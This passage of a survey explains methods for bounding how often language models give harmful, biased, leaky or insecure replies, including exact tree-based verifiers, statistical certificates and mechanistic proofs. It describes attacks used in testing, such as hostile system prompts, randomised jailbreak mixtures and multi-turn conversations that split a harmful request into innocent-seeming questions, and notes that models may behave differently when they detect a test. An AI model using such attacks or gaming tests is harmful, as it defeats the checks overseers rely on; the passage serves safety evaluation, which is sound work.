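- **Insecure code.** A C or C++ file breaks off just before a line that a security benchmark labels insecure, and the model continues it.
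- **Toxicity.** The model finishes a sentence chosen because it tends to draw out toxic text.

Every prompt also includes a hostile system prompt, so the results describe models under attack rather than in ordinary use. BEAVER certifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound is below 0.9 and as safe if the lower bound is at least 0.9. The tolerance was 0.01 for privacy and 0.001 for the other tasks, with budgets of 500 and 2,500 forward passes per prompt, respectively. The counts below combine the five models, giving 1,500 verdicts per task.

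| | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 16 tokens | 32 tokens | 32 tokens |
| Certified risky | 768 | 592 | 969 |
| Certified safe | 641 | 214 | 218 |
| Undecided | 91 | 694 | 313 |
| Undecided with sound sampling | 96 | 889 | 1,172 |
| Forward passes per prompt | 19 | 1,139 | 538 |
| Time per prompt | 3.5 s | 133 s | 123 s |

A model's results on one task were a poor predictor of its results on another. For toxicity, Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts, 54 out of 300, compared with 281 for Gemma-3-12B. For insecure code, the counts were close, with 103 for Qwen3-4B and 117 for Gemma-3-12B.

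Wadhwa and colleagues' baseline, "sound sampling", draws replies at random and uses the exact probability of each new one to update the bounds. A repeated reply adds nothing, and every reply takes one forward pass per token, even if it begins like an earlier one. For privacy, where a few addresses carry most of the probability, sampling reached almost the same verdicts as BEAVER but used 13 times as many forward passes. For toxicity it used 4.4 times as many, and BEAVER still certified risk in 7.6 times as many prompts. The difference was smaller for code, where sampling used 1.5 times as many passes and BEAVER certified risk in 1.2 times as many prompts.

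The toxicity result looks less impressive when compared with ordinary statistical sampling. If a prompt satisfies $P(p) \ge 0.9$, the chance that three random replies all violate the oracle is at most $0.1^3 = 0.001$, so three toxic replies in a row are enough to call a prompt risky with 99.9% confidence. For Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER's average bounds put the non-toxic share of replies between 3% and 32%, so a handful of samples would have been enough to classify most of those 281 prompts as risky. The sampling baseline did badly because it also had to prove each verdict, which it could do only by collecting distinct replies until their total probability exceeded 10%. BEAVER's verdicts have no error rate, which matters most when combining thousands of them.

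The running times are practical for a developer. Processing 32 prompts at once, BEAVER finished all 300 prompts of a task in under 25 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or two for the 70-billion-parameter model. For code, 90% of the time was spent on forward passes. For toxicity, 73% was spent on the toxicity classifier, because BEAVER runs it on every node of the trie, about 3,400 nodes on average. Using a large language model instead of the classifier would take far longer.

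The undecided prompts are a bigger problem than the running time. They make up 46% of the prompts for insecure code and 21% for toxicity, and lowering the tolerance reduces their number only slowly. For Qwen3-4B on the code task, lowering it from 0.001 to 0.0001 reduced the undecided prompts from 143 to 99 out of 300, but raised the average number of forward passes from about 1,160 to 6,125.

Changing how the software picks tokens made a much larger difference. At temperature 1, all of the model's many improbable replies count. Wadhwa and colleagues also verified Qwen3-4B at temperature 0.7, with each pick restricted to the 20 most likely tokens and to the top 80% of the probability. On the code task, this left only nine prompts undecided, at about 305 forward passes each. The number of safe prompts rose from 53 to 189, while the number of risky ones hardly changed. When the software always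 picked the most likely token, BEAVER decided every prompt in an average of 27 forward passes. An operator can verify the distribution its service actually uses, which is probably easier than verifying the model at temperature 1.

Repeated runs with the same settings gave different results for three to six of 300 prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute this to the serving software, which returned slightly different probabilities each time. BEAVER's arithmetic is exact for the probabilities it receives, but a prompt very close to the threshold could get a different verdict on another run.

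### LLMchecker and truncated generation

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies standard tools for analysing random systems to this problem. Its program, LLMchecker, represents text generation as a Markov chain, a system that moves at random between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Text generation fits this description if the state is the whole text so far. A separate program scores each text, for instance on how far its wording leans towards men or women.

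The user then writes a query in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic that can express probabilities. The query

$$P(\mathsf{F}\; \mathit{gender} > 0)$$

means "the probability that the text at some point leans male". Replacing $\mathsf{F}$ ("eventually") with $\mathsf{G}$ ("always") would ask for the probability that it leans male throughout. An existing model checker called Storm computes the answer.

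To keep the chain small, LLMchecker truncates it. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold $\alpha$, but never more than $k$ tokens. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state where the text stops.

In one test, several models continued the opening "The player won because" for five tokens, with $\alpha = 0.8$ and $k = 15$. For Mistral-7B, the probability of a male-leaning continuation was 0.0365 and that of a female-leaning one was 0.0030. Each query involved a chain of more than 250,000 states. LLMchecker took over six hours to generate the chain, and Storm took about seven more hours to build its model and check the query.

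Such results, which Gross and colleagues call exact, are exact only for the truncated process. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses the same truncation and calculates how much of the original process it preserves. If the limit of $k$ tokens never takes effect, the retained part of a tree with $L$ steps has a probability of at least $\alpha^L$. Here that is $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$, so up to 67% of the probability may have gone to terminal states. The loss can be greater if the limit does take effect.

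The retained tokens keep their original probabilities, so 0.0365 is a sound lower bound for the real Mistral-7B. But the true value could be as high as $0.0365 + 0.67 \approx 0.71$, and the range for leaning female is almost as wide, so the test doesn't prove that the model favours men, although it probably does. It would be easy to get an upper bound of the kind that BEAVER reports by having Storm also compute the probability of ending in a terminal state and adding this to the first answer.

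Every state in LLMchecker's chain has its own identification number, so two different texts never share a state and the chain is a tree. For a question about finished texts, the model checker gives the same answer as adding up the probabilities of the leaves. It is more useful for questions about the order of events within a text.

Kapoor and colleagues process each level of the tree in batches, which cuts the number of successive rounds of computation from one per node to one per level. A language model, Qwen2.5-7B, then classifies the texts at the ends of the branches as harmful or not. They tested four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. When the software always picked the most likely token, all four models had a 0% rate of harmful replies, so they would appear equally safe in a test that used only these replies. But the truncated trees gave a harmful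 probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B, against 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The figure for Mistral is only as meaningful as the judge's verdicts, which were based on very short replies. The trees were eight tokens deep with at most two branches per node. Eight tokens are rarely enough to contain anything harmful, so the judge was presumably predicting whether each reply would become harmful. Kapoor and colleagues put 30 of the requests into 18 templates, sampled 100 completions of each combination and had a different classifier judge them. The trees' harmful probability predicted the rate of harmful completions in these samples moderately well, with a rank correlation between 0.53 and 0.73, depending on the model.

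### Bounds that count only the harm

Failures too rare for sampling to find may worry a developer more than prompts that fail 10% of the time. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search for these rare failures and give a lower bound on the probability of harm.

The search uses the model's internal activations as a guide. To find a direction that tends to go with harmful text, it averages the activations over 64 harmful replies to the prompt and over 64 harmless ones, then subtracts one average from the other. It scores an opening higher if its activations point in that direction and if the opening is probable, and expands the highest-scoring one. If the oracle flags an opening as harmful, the search adds its probability to the total and moves on, on the assumption that nothing later can make the reply harmless. This process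 uses half of the budget. With the other half, the search extends the most promising openings by always adding the most likely token.

Nobody has proved that the direction represents harm, but the bound holds either way. It is the sum of the exact probabilities of the flagged openings, and no response begins with two of them, so no response is counted twice. Any harmful responses that the search misses make the true probability higher than this sum. If the direction were useless as a guide, the search would find little, and the bound would be correct but close to zero.

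For the same reason, the method can show that a model is harmful but never that it is safe. A bound of zero could mean that the model is harmless or that the search missed its harmful replies. The method leaves out the harmless replies, whose probabilities BEAVER adds up to get its lower bound on $P(p)$. Including them would hardly help when harm is rare, because to prove that harm occurs less than once in a million replies, a verifier would have to classify replies covering all but a millionth of the probability as harmful or harmless.

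In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues prompted Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens in total. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and gave a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.052 for the probability of harm. The guided search gave a lower bound of about $4 \times 10^{-7}$. For Phi-4 and another prompt, the interval ran from 0 to at most 0.284, and the lower bounds were around $10^{-14}$.

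Softmax already guarantees that the chance of harm is above zero, so the importance of these numbers depends on their size. A rate of $4 \times 10^{-7}$ is about one reply in 2.4 million, which a popular service would produce regularly. A developer can ignore a rate of $10^{-14}$, or one in 100 trillion, unless the true rate is much higher, which the method can't rule out. The example replies are still useful, since a developer can train the model not to give them.

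Wadhwa and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 prompts per task and two models, using their own implementation of the guided search and a budget matched to BEAVER's. On the code task, the search certified 12 prompts as risky for one model and 13 for the other, while BEAVER certified 19 and 18. On the toxicity task, the search certified 6 and 20, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. This fairly tests how well each method finds violations with a total probability above 10%, but Nazeri and colleagues designed the guided search for violations many orders of magnitude rarer.

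One-sided bounds are also useful for checking whether a model has memorised a text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) keeps a limited number of the most probable continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of those that nearly match a passage from the training data. The total is a sound lower bound on the chance that the model reproduces the passage nearly verbatim. The bound can be zero if the search drops every match, but this is less likely for a memorised passage because nearly all its tokens rank high among the model's predictions.

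### Answers that follow a reasoning chain

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. No method described here could explore the tree of all such chains. Wadhwa and colleagues instead sampled a chain, treated it as part of the prompt and ran BEAVER on the answer. The bounds are sound for the answers that follow that particular chain. Wadhwa and colleagues used this method to study whether someone who reads the chain would know what to expect from the answer.

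They took ten prompts each from the code and toxicity tasks and sampled 50 chains per prompt from each of two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, for a total of 500 chains per model and task. A toxicity chain counted as safe if its last three paragraphs stated a decision to refuse, and a code chain counted as safe if its last code block passed the oracle.

| Model | Task | Safe chains | Safe chains with an answer certified risky |
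|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Toxicity | 103 | 6 (5.8%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Toxicity | 301 | 9 (3.0%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Insecure code | 49 | 11 (22%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Insecure code | 164 | 80 (49%) |

For toxicity, the chain helps predict whether the answer will be risky. When the chain did not contain a refusal, the answer was provably risky 58% of the time for the first model and 51% for the second.

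Wadhwa and colleagues looked at some of the code cases where the draft in the chain passed as safe but the answer was insecure. The draft had passed because it stopped before the line that the benchmark marks as insecure, and the answer then included that line. So the experiment doesn't show that the models plan something safe and then write something dangerous, but it does show that a monitor which runs a code scanner on the chain would miss many insecure answers. With only ten prompts per task, the percentages could easily be quite different on another set.

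In the toxicity runs, BEAVER also failed to certify most answers as safe when the chain contained a decision to refuse. It succeeded for 45 of the 103 such chains from the first model and one of the 301 from the second. A model can word a refusal in a huge number of ways, and if each wording has a probability below the tolerance, BEAVER resolves none of them.

### Why long and uncertain responses are hard

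Those refusals were at most 32 tokens long. Longer responses widen the interval between the bounds, but at a fixed tolerance $\varepsilon$, the number of forward passes grows at most linearly with length. The probabilities of all the openings of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ of them can be above $\varepsilon$. With 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER never needs more than 32,000 forward passes.

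If a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens and its replies are always 32 tokens long, every ten-token opening has a probability of $2^{-10} \approx 0.00098$, which is below the tolerance. BEAVER stops after 1,023 forward passes, before completing any reply, and its bounds are still 0 and 1 unless it has already found a violation. Exploring the whole tree would take $2^{32} - 1$ forward passes, or about 4.3 billion.

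Now suppose the model gives its likeliest token a probability of 99% at every step. Following the likeliest branch for 32 steps gives one complete reply with a probability of $0.99^{32} \approx 0.72$, so 32 forward passes account for most of the probability. But at 500 tokens, roughly a page of text, the same branch has a probability of only $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$, and the rest is spread over too many replies to add up.

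For this reason, all of these experiments limit the length of replies, and BEAVER treats a reply that reaches the limit as complete. With a limit of 32 tokens, a certificate of safety doesn't extend to longer replies, because a violation may first appear after the limit. A certificate of risk does extend to them if the violation is one that later tokens can't undo, such as certain insecure code.

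The bounds also require next-token probabilities and are only as reliable as the oracle, and each holds for one exact prompt. Gross and colleagues replaced "player" in their prompt with near-synonyms and found that "athlete" and "champ" made a male-leaning continuation much more likely than "contestant" or "jock" did. Changing a word produces a different tree, so the verifier has to start again from the root.

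## Statistical certificates over many prompts

To get a guarantee about more than one prompt, a developer can draw prompts at random, test each one and calculate a bound on how often the model fails. This requires only the model's replies, so it also works on commercial models that don't expose token probabilities. The guarantee applies to a stated prompt distribution and has a small, known chance of being wrong.

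### How many clean samples a bound requires

The procedure has four steps:

1. Define a random process that generates prompts.
2. Draw $n$ prompts from it independently.
3. Get one reply to each prompt and run the oracle on it.
4. Count the $k$ failures and compute a confidence interval for the true failure rate $p$.

Most certifiers use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934. For $k$ observed failures, the lower end of a 95% interval is the failure rate at which $k$ or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. The method is conservative, meaning that these intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

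Suppose a developer tests 300 prompts and finds no failures. If each reply fails with probability $p$, the chance of 300 clean replies is $(1-p)^{300}$. Only the upper limit matters here, so the developer can use the whole 5% on it and solve $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The failure rate is therefore below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were above that limit, fewer than one in twenty such tests would show no failures.

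For small rates the limit is close to $3/n$. Certifying a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean samples, and certifying one below one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the second figure to 4.7 million. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many samples.

The rate $p$ is an average over both prompts and replies. A rate of 1% could mean that the model fails on every prompt once in 100 replies, or that it fails every time on one prompt in 100. An attacker would much prefer the second case, but a test with one reply per prompt can't distinguish it from the first.

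### Bias between groups

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure to fairness. Each sample is a pair of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to finish a sentence about a male engineer and about a female one. Both prompts start with the same randomly generated prefix, and an automatic detector compares the two replies for bias. The study uses 250 pairs about gender and professions and 48 about racial stereotypes. For each pair and each kind of prefix, the researchers drew 50 prefixes and computed a 95% interval.

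One kind of prefix is a string of random tokens. Another is a well-known jailbreak with instructions from other jailbreaks inserted at random places and an occasional token swapped. A third is the same jailbreak with noise added to its vectors inside the model, which requires access to the weights. The table gives results for the profession pairs.

| Model | Unbiased with the original jailbreak | Average bounds with random mixtures |
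|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 92–100% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are useful mainly as evidence about the method. A benchmark that used the original jailbreak would have found almost no bias in GPT-4, but random variations on it did find some. On the profession pairs, random tokens had little effect on any of the nine models. The average lower bounds were 92% or 93%, about as high as 50 samples allow, because even 50 unbiased responses give a lower bound of only 93%. Some models did worse on the pairs about racial stereotypes. Llama-2 7B was unbiased 97.5% of the time without a prefix, but its average bounds with random tokens were 79–96%. Vicuna-13B's bounds were 71–92%, though it was unbiased only 88.7% of the time even without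 a prefix.

The ranges in the table are averages of 250 separate intervals, so they indicate how precisely 50 samples estimate the rate for a typical pair. The model's average rate over all 250 pairs is estimated from 12,500 samples. If the draws for different pairs were independent, sampling error in that average would be at most about one percentage point.

The detector is a bigger source of error. It agreed with human raters' judgements of bias in 76% of cases. It also counts a pair of refusals as unbiased, which explains some of the high scores for Claude and Llama. Chaudhary and colleagues would prefer a neutral, useful answer to a refusal.

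### Conversations as paths through a graph

Attackers can spread a harmful request over several messages that each look innocent. Certifying a model against this requires a probability distribution over whole conversations. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a graph of related questions.

The method starts from 68 harmful requests in a public benchmark, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each request, language models write 100 milder questions about relevant people or books. For a request about explosives, one question might be what Alfred Nobel's main contribution to history was. Software then links two questions if their meanings are similar but not nearly identical. A conversation is a path along these links that never repeats a question.

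For example, suppose four questions, A, B, C and D, are all linked to each other except B and D. To generate a three-question conversation, the procedure picks the last question at random and works backwards, choosing each earlier question at random from the unused questions linked to the one after it. It produces the conversation C, B, A with probability $\frac14 \times \frac13 \times 1 = \frac1{12}$, because A is linked to three questions and C is the only unused question linked to B. It produces D, A, B with probability $\frac14 \times \frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac1{16}$. Because the conversations are not equally likely, a certified failure probability of 40% need not mean that 40% of the possible conversations fail.

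Wang and colleagues use four distributions:

- **Random questions** ignore the links, and each question has a 20% chance of getting a jailbreak prefix.
- **Ordinary paths** follow the links and can end anywhere.
- **Targeted paths** end with a question close to the harmful request.
- **Adaptive paths** tend to move closer to the harmful request after the model answers and further away after it refuses.

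A conversation fails if GPT-4o judges that any reply provides what the harmful request asks for. The researchers sampled 50 conversations for each request and distribution. The table gives the median bounds on the probability of failure.

| Model | Cybercrime, random questions | Cybercrime, targeted paths | Chemical and biological, targeted paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 22.9–50.8% |
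| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 53.3–80.5% | 43.2–71.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 43.2–71.8% | 19.5–45.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 4.5–24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 0.1–10.6% |
| Nova Premier | 0.0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 1.3–16.5% |

All six models are now old. For some of them, the results depend heavily on the choice of distribution. Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with random questions and jailbreaks would have concluded that it was fairly resistant to cybercrime requests, but coherent conversations succeeded against it much more often. Nova Premier's low rates come largely from built-in guardrails that block suspicious content, so they reflect the filtered service more than the model.

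The transcripts suggest two reasons why conversations work. Models often refused a question on its own but answered it after a few other questions, even unrelated ones. Earlier turns also made vague questions specific. A model asked with no context how "he" purified a substance gives general chemistry, but after a discussion of the person who first isolated a particular toxin, the same question clearly refers to that toxin.

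Wang and colleagues argue that tests with fixed questions underestimate the risk. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower bound was more than five percentage points above the failure rate for single questions in 157 of 160 cybercrime certificates. It exceeded the failure rate for fixed five-question conversations by that margin in only 22 of the 160. For gpt-oss-120b, the count for five-question conversations was 2, and for Nova Premier it was 0. Much of the extra risk therefore seems to come from asking questions in a conversation, rather than from sampling a huge number of conversations. However, the comparison is biased against the certificates because it uses their lower bounds, which can be well below the observed failure rate. For example, 25 failures in 50 conversations give a lower bound of only 36%.

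### Lumos, a language for specifications

Each of these certifiers has its own code for generating prompts, and a mistake in that code can invalidate the statistics without being noticed. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small programming language for this task. A Lumos program defines a graph, samples some of its nodes, inserts their text into a template, sends the result to the model and passes the reply to an oracle. One line sets the number of samples, the confidence level and the statistical method. Lumos then runs the rest of the program once per sample, from the same starting state but with fresh random numbers each time.

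The researchers rewrote the bias and conversation tests in Lumos, along with a test of medical knowledge from earlier work by Chaudhary, Jain and Singh. The medical test uses a database that links drugs to diseases. The program picks a drug, a disease it treats and a disease that makes it dangerous to take, then asks the model a multiple-choice question about which drug fits both descriptions. It also supplies a long text that contains the relevant facts. The database holds the right answer, so a string match can serve as the oracle. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) have a similar certifier for whether an agent selects the correct tool for a task.

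Lumos can also call other software. In a new test of models that take images, it samples a simple description of a road scene, such as a car with a barrier ahead in heavy rain, and a driving simulator renders it. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about the picture. Chaudhary and colleagues tested two 7-billion-parameter models on 200 pictures per condition. The table shows 95% bounds on the probability of a correct answer.

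| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA-1.5 | 89–96% | 50–62% |
| Is a right turn possible? | Qwen2-VL | 78–88% | 3–10% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | LLaVA-1.5 | 19–30% | 58–71% |
| Is it necessary to stop here? | Qwen2-VL | 49–61% | 79–90% |

Qwen2-VL answers the right-turn question correctly at most 10% of the time in the rain. The road is clear in every picture, so the correct answer is always "yes" and every failure is a needless "no". In Chaudhary and colleagues' example, Qwen2-VL advises against the turn because of poor visibility. They describe the incorrect answers as unsafe. A car that refused to make clear turns would be irritating, and perhaps dangerous if it stopped in traffic, but that is a different problem from turning into an obstacle.

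The question about stopping comes closer to that. In clear weather, LLaVA-1.5 does worse than chance, and in one example its answer is that the road is clear when the image shows a barrier. Both models do better on this question in the rain, possibly because rain makes them more likely to choose stopping in general. The bounds combine needless stops with missed barriers, so they can't show whether this is the reason. A separate certificate for each kind of error would be more useful to a car maker.

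Chaudhary and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write Lumos programs from English descriptions. It produced correct programs for every specification in the paper after up to three revisions of each description. The programs had about half as many lines as equivalent Python. People checked that they were correct by comparing them with human-written versions, which is easier when programs are shorter.

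### Exact bounds for sampled prompts

All of these certificates rely on a single reply to each sampled prompt or conversation. Wadhwa and colleagues instead use BEAVER, which bounds the satisfaction probability for a prompt without sampling replies, so the only randomness comes from the choice of prompts. For each task, they draw 300 prompts from their collections of hostile system prompts and user requests, count those that BEAVER proves risky, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share of risky prompts in the whole collection.

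On the privacy task, a prompt is risky if more than one in ten replies contains an address from the Enron list. BEAVER proved between 145 and 162 of the 300 prompts risky, depending on the model. For each of the five models, this means with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the prompts in the collection are risky. The paper's introduction wrongly extends the 42% figure to all three tasks. The lowest certified share is 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxicity, although for three of the models at least 83% of the toxicity prompts are risky.

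BEAVER leaves some prompts undecided, and these are counted as not risky even though some may well be. The true share of risky prompts can therefore be higher than the counted share but never lower. This makes the lower end of the interval a valid lower bound on the true share, but the upper end is not a valid upper bound.

For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, BEAVER proved 103 of 300 prompts risky and left 143 undecided, and the published interval runs from 29% to 40%. Counting the undecided prompts as risky brings the total to 246 and gives a valid upper limit of about 86%, so the true risky share could be anywhere between 29% and 86%. On the privacy task, BEAVER decided every prompt for this model, so the published interval of 45% to 57% is valid at both ends.

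The collections are less varied than their size suggests. The privacy collection has 10,000 prompts, but their system prompts are all variations on one text, which presents the model as a tool for repairing database records. After each sentence, a generator inserts each of 20 extra instructions with a probability of 5%. The 42% therefore applies only to this one attack, which targets 50 people's addresses.

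Sampling may not be necessary here. When run in batches, BEAVER takes 0.4 seconds per privacy prompt on average, so it could check all 10,000 in a little over an hour. The code and toxicity collections would take five or six hours each. A developer could then report exact counts of risky, safe and undecided prompts, with no confidence level. Sampling is essential when a distribution has too many prompts to check them all.

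Lumos can also run BEAVER inside a program and average its bounds over the sampled prompts, which bounds the average probability of a leak instead of the share of risky prompts. In ten tests, each with 50 random hostile prefixes, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B keeps the address private with an average probability between 52% and 76%. When they instead sampled one reply per prompt with the model's default settings for picking tokens, the bounds on privacy were 94% to 99%. They attribute the difference to those settings, which exclude many replies that BEAVER counts. A certificate that omits the settings could mislead someone who runs the model differently.

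### How a certificate can fail

A certificate can fail when people send different prompts from those in the test distribution. A moderate difference is tolerable if its size has a known limit. For example, if the certified failure rate is 1% and no prompt is more than ten times as likely in real use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most 10%. No such limit holds for attackers, because they reuse whatever prompt works. The result can also be invalid if the model detects test prompts and responds to them differently, even when real prompts have similar wording.

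Dependence between samples is easier to overlook. Suppose the 300 clean prompts are really 30 paraphrases of each of 10 requests, and a model that fails on one paraphrase of a request fails on all of them. The test then contains only 10 independent observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%$, rather than the 1% that 300 independent prompts would give. The 300 privacy prompts avoid this problem because Wadhwa and colleagues drew them independently from a fixed collection and make a claim only about that collection. A claim about people outside the collection would rest on at most 50 independent cases.

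Software can also make samples dependent, for example when a judge keeps earlier replies in its context or a server returns cached answers. Lumos therefore requires every external tool to start afresh for each sample and to behave the same way throughout the test. If a provider updates a hosted judge during the test, the update breaks the second requirement, and the user may never find out.

A greater temptation is to keep testing new versions of a model until one passes. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 4.9% chance of giving 300 clean replies. If a developer tests 20 versions, all with that failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.951^{20} \approx 63\%$. Publishing a certificate for the version that passed would be misleading, even though the calculation was correct. The developer can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% error among the 20 tests,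 which raises the requirement from about 300 clean samples to about 600 for each version. The developer also has to draw new prompts each time, because a model trained on its earlier failures will do better on the old prompts.

The same problem affects anyone who searches a long list of certificates for the most striking one. Wang and colleagues computed 1,632 intervals for their main results, one for each combination of six models, 68 requests and four distributions. At 95% confidence, up to about 80 could be expected to miss the true value. These misses have little effect on the medians in the table, but they are a reason for caution about any single request that looks unusually safe or dangerous.

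A new system prompt can invalidate a certificate just as new weights do, so an operator who adds even a paragraph of instructions about tone has, strictly speaking, an untested system. The bias certificates show how sensitive models are to the text before a question: random insertions into a jailbreak made GPT-4 noticeably more biased than the original jailbreak did.

Finally, a correct certificate can still permit many failures. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a certified failure rate of one in a million allows 100 failures a day. To be 95% confident that the expected number of failures over a year is below one, the operator would need to run about three times as many tests as the service has conversations in that year, all without a failure. No operator will run that many tests, so sampling can't provide this assurance for a popular product.

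### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

A tester can forecast failures beyond the sampled prompts by measuring how likely each prompt is to cause one. Two prompts may both yield 100 harmless replies even if one has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a harmful reply and the other a one-in-a-billion chance. A Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't reflect this difference. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a given behaviour for each prompt and study how the highest probability in a sample grows with sample size.

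Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 random prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a one-in-100 chance. The developer can make this prediction after testing 10,000 prompts, without seeing any harmful replies. A Clopper–Pearson bound from one clean reply to each of those prompts would only put the average failure rate below about three in 10,000.

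The forecast depends on the pattern continuing, which the sample can't guarantee. One prompt in 50 million might contain a new jailbreak that works nearly every time. A sample of 10,000 prompts would almost certainly miss it, and the trend among ordinary prompts wouldn't reveal it. A confidence interval around the fitted line doesn't account for this risk, because it is calculated on the assumption that the line has the right shape. Like certificates, forecasts also need prompts that resemble those in real use.

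A developer can test a forecast by fitting it to a small sample and checking its predictions against a larger one. If the forecast is accurate at 100,000 prompts, the developer has some reason to trust it at a million, but much less at a trillion. Forecasts are probably most useful as warnings. If the trend points to harmful replies within a week of release, the developer has good reason to delay, but a reassuring trend does not rule out kinds of failure that were absent from the sample.

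## Proofs and estimates based on the model's internal mechanisms

A random sample of prompts can easily miss a rare jailbreak, but whatever makes the jailbreak work is already in the weights. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms that people can follow. A verifier with such an algorithm could reason about all inputs at once, including those outside the sample.

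### Shorter proofs from a known algorithm

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on a very small task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. (This is not the Gross who worked on LLMchecker.) They trained 151 transformers, each with one attention head and about 8,300 parameters, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models are right for 99.92% of all possible sequences.

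The researchers then worked out how the models find the largest number. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. Softmax is exponential, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the one below it, and 50 gets nearly 500 times as much as 45. The head copies whatever it attends to into the output, so the model outputs the largest number.

The property to prove is a lower bound on accuracy when all sequences are equally likely. There are $64^4$ sequences, or about 16.8 million, so one possible proof is to run the model on all of them. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number in the sequence multiplies the work by at least 64.

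A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. A mixture of small numbers can't mislead the model more than the worst of them could alone. Roughly speaking, if the model is right on 50, 12, 12, 41 and on 50, 30, 30, 41, it must also be right on 50, 12, 30, 41. The proof therefore only has to check sequences that combine the largest number, the last number and copies of one other. (The last number needs separate treatment because the model answers from that position.)

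Even shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by grouping all the numbers well below the largest and assuming the worst case for the group. This weakens the guarantee only slightly if the model really does ignore small numbers.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
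| Group the small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a trick for adding up errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because they could still check every one, so the reduction isn't necessary here. With ten numbers there would be about $10^{18}$ sequences to check, while the work for the second proof grows only with the square of the sequence length.

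Testing on random sequences would bound these models' accuracy more tightly. A typical model would probably get 300 random sequences right, which would put its accuracy above 99% with 95% confidence. The proof covers every sequence and its bound is certain, but a bound of 95.3% still allows the model to fail on up to 4.7% of sequences. If someone secretly trained a model to fail on one chosen sequence, its accuracy would fall by only 0.000006 percentage points, and none of the shorter proofs would detect the change.

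### Small errors that add up

The trick in the table deals with a problem familiar from interval arithmetic. Suppose one part of a calculation contributes $y$, which is between 0 and 10, and another contributes $-y$ plus an error of at most 0.1 in either direction. The total is never below $-0.1$. Taking the minimum of each part separately gives $-10.1$, because $y$ is then 0 in one part and 10 in the other. Moving the predictable $-y$ into the first part before taking the minimum gives $-0.1$. In the models, this trick doubled the proved accuracy.

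A proof based on a model's internal mechanisms works only for errors that somebody understands. In the model Gross and colleagues studied, the attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product is very simple, with a main pattern about 620 times as strong as the next one. Simplifying each matrix before multiplying would have saved more work, but the proof would then have to assume that the four resulting errors combine in the worst possible way. This made the limit on the total error orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy bound was worthless.

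The same thing happens with any large collection of small errors. If 100 independent errors are each $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, their sum typically has a magnitude of around 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use any information about their signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such noise cancels out. If so, it would be harder for compact proofs to give tight bounds for large networks, where errors can arise in many more places.

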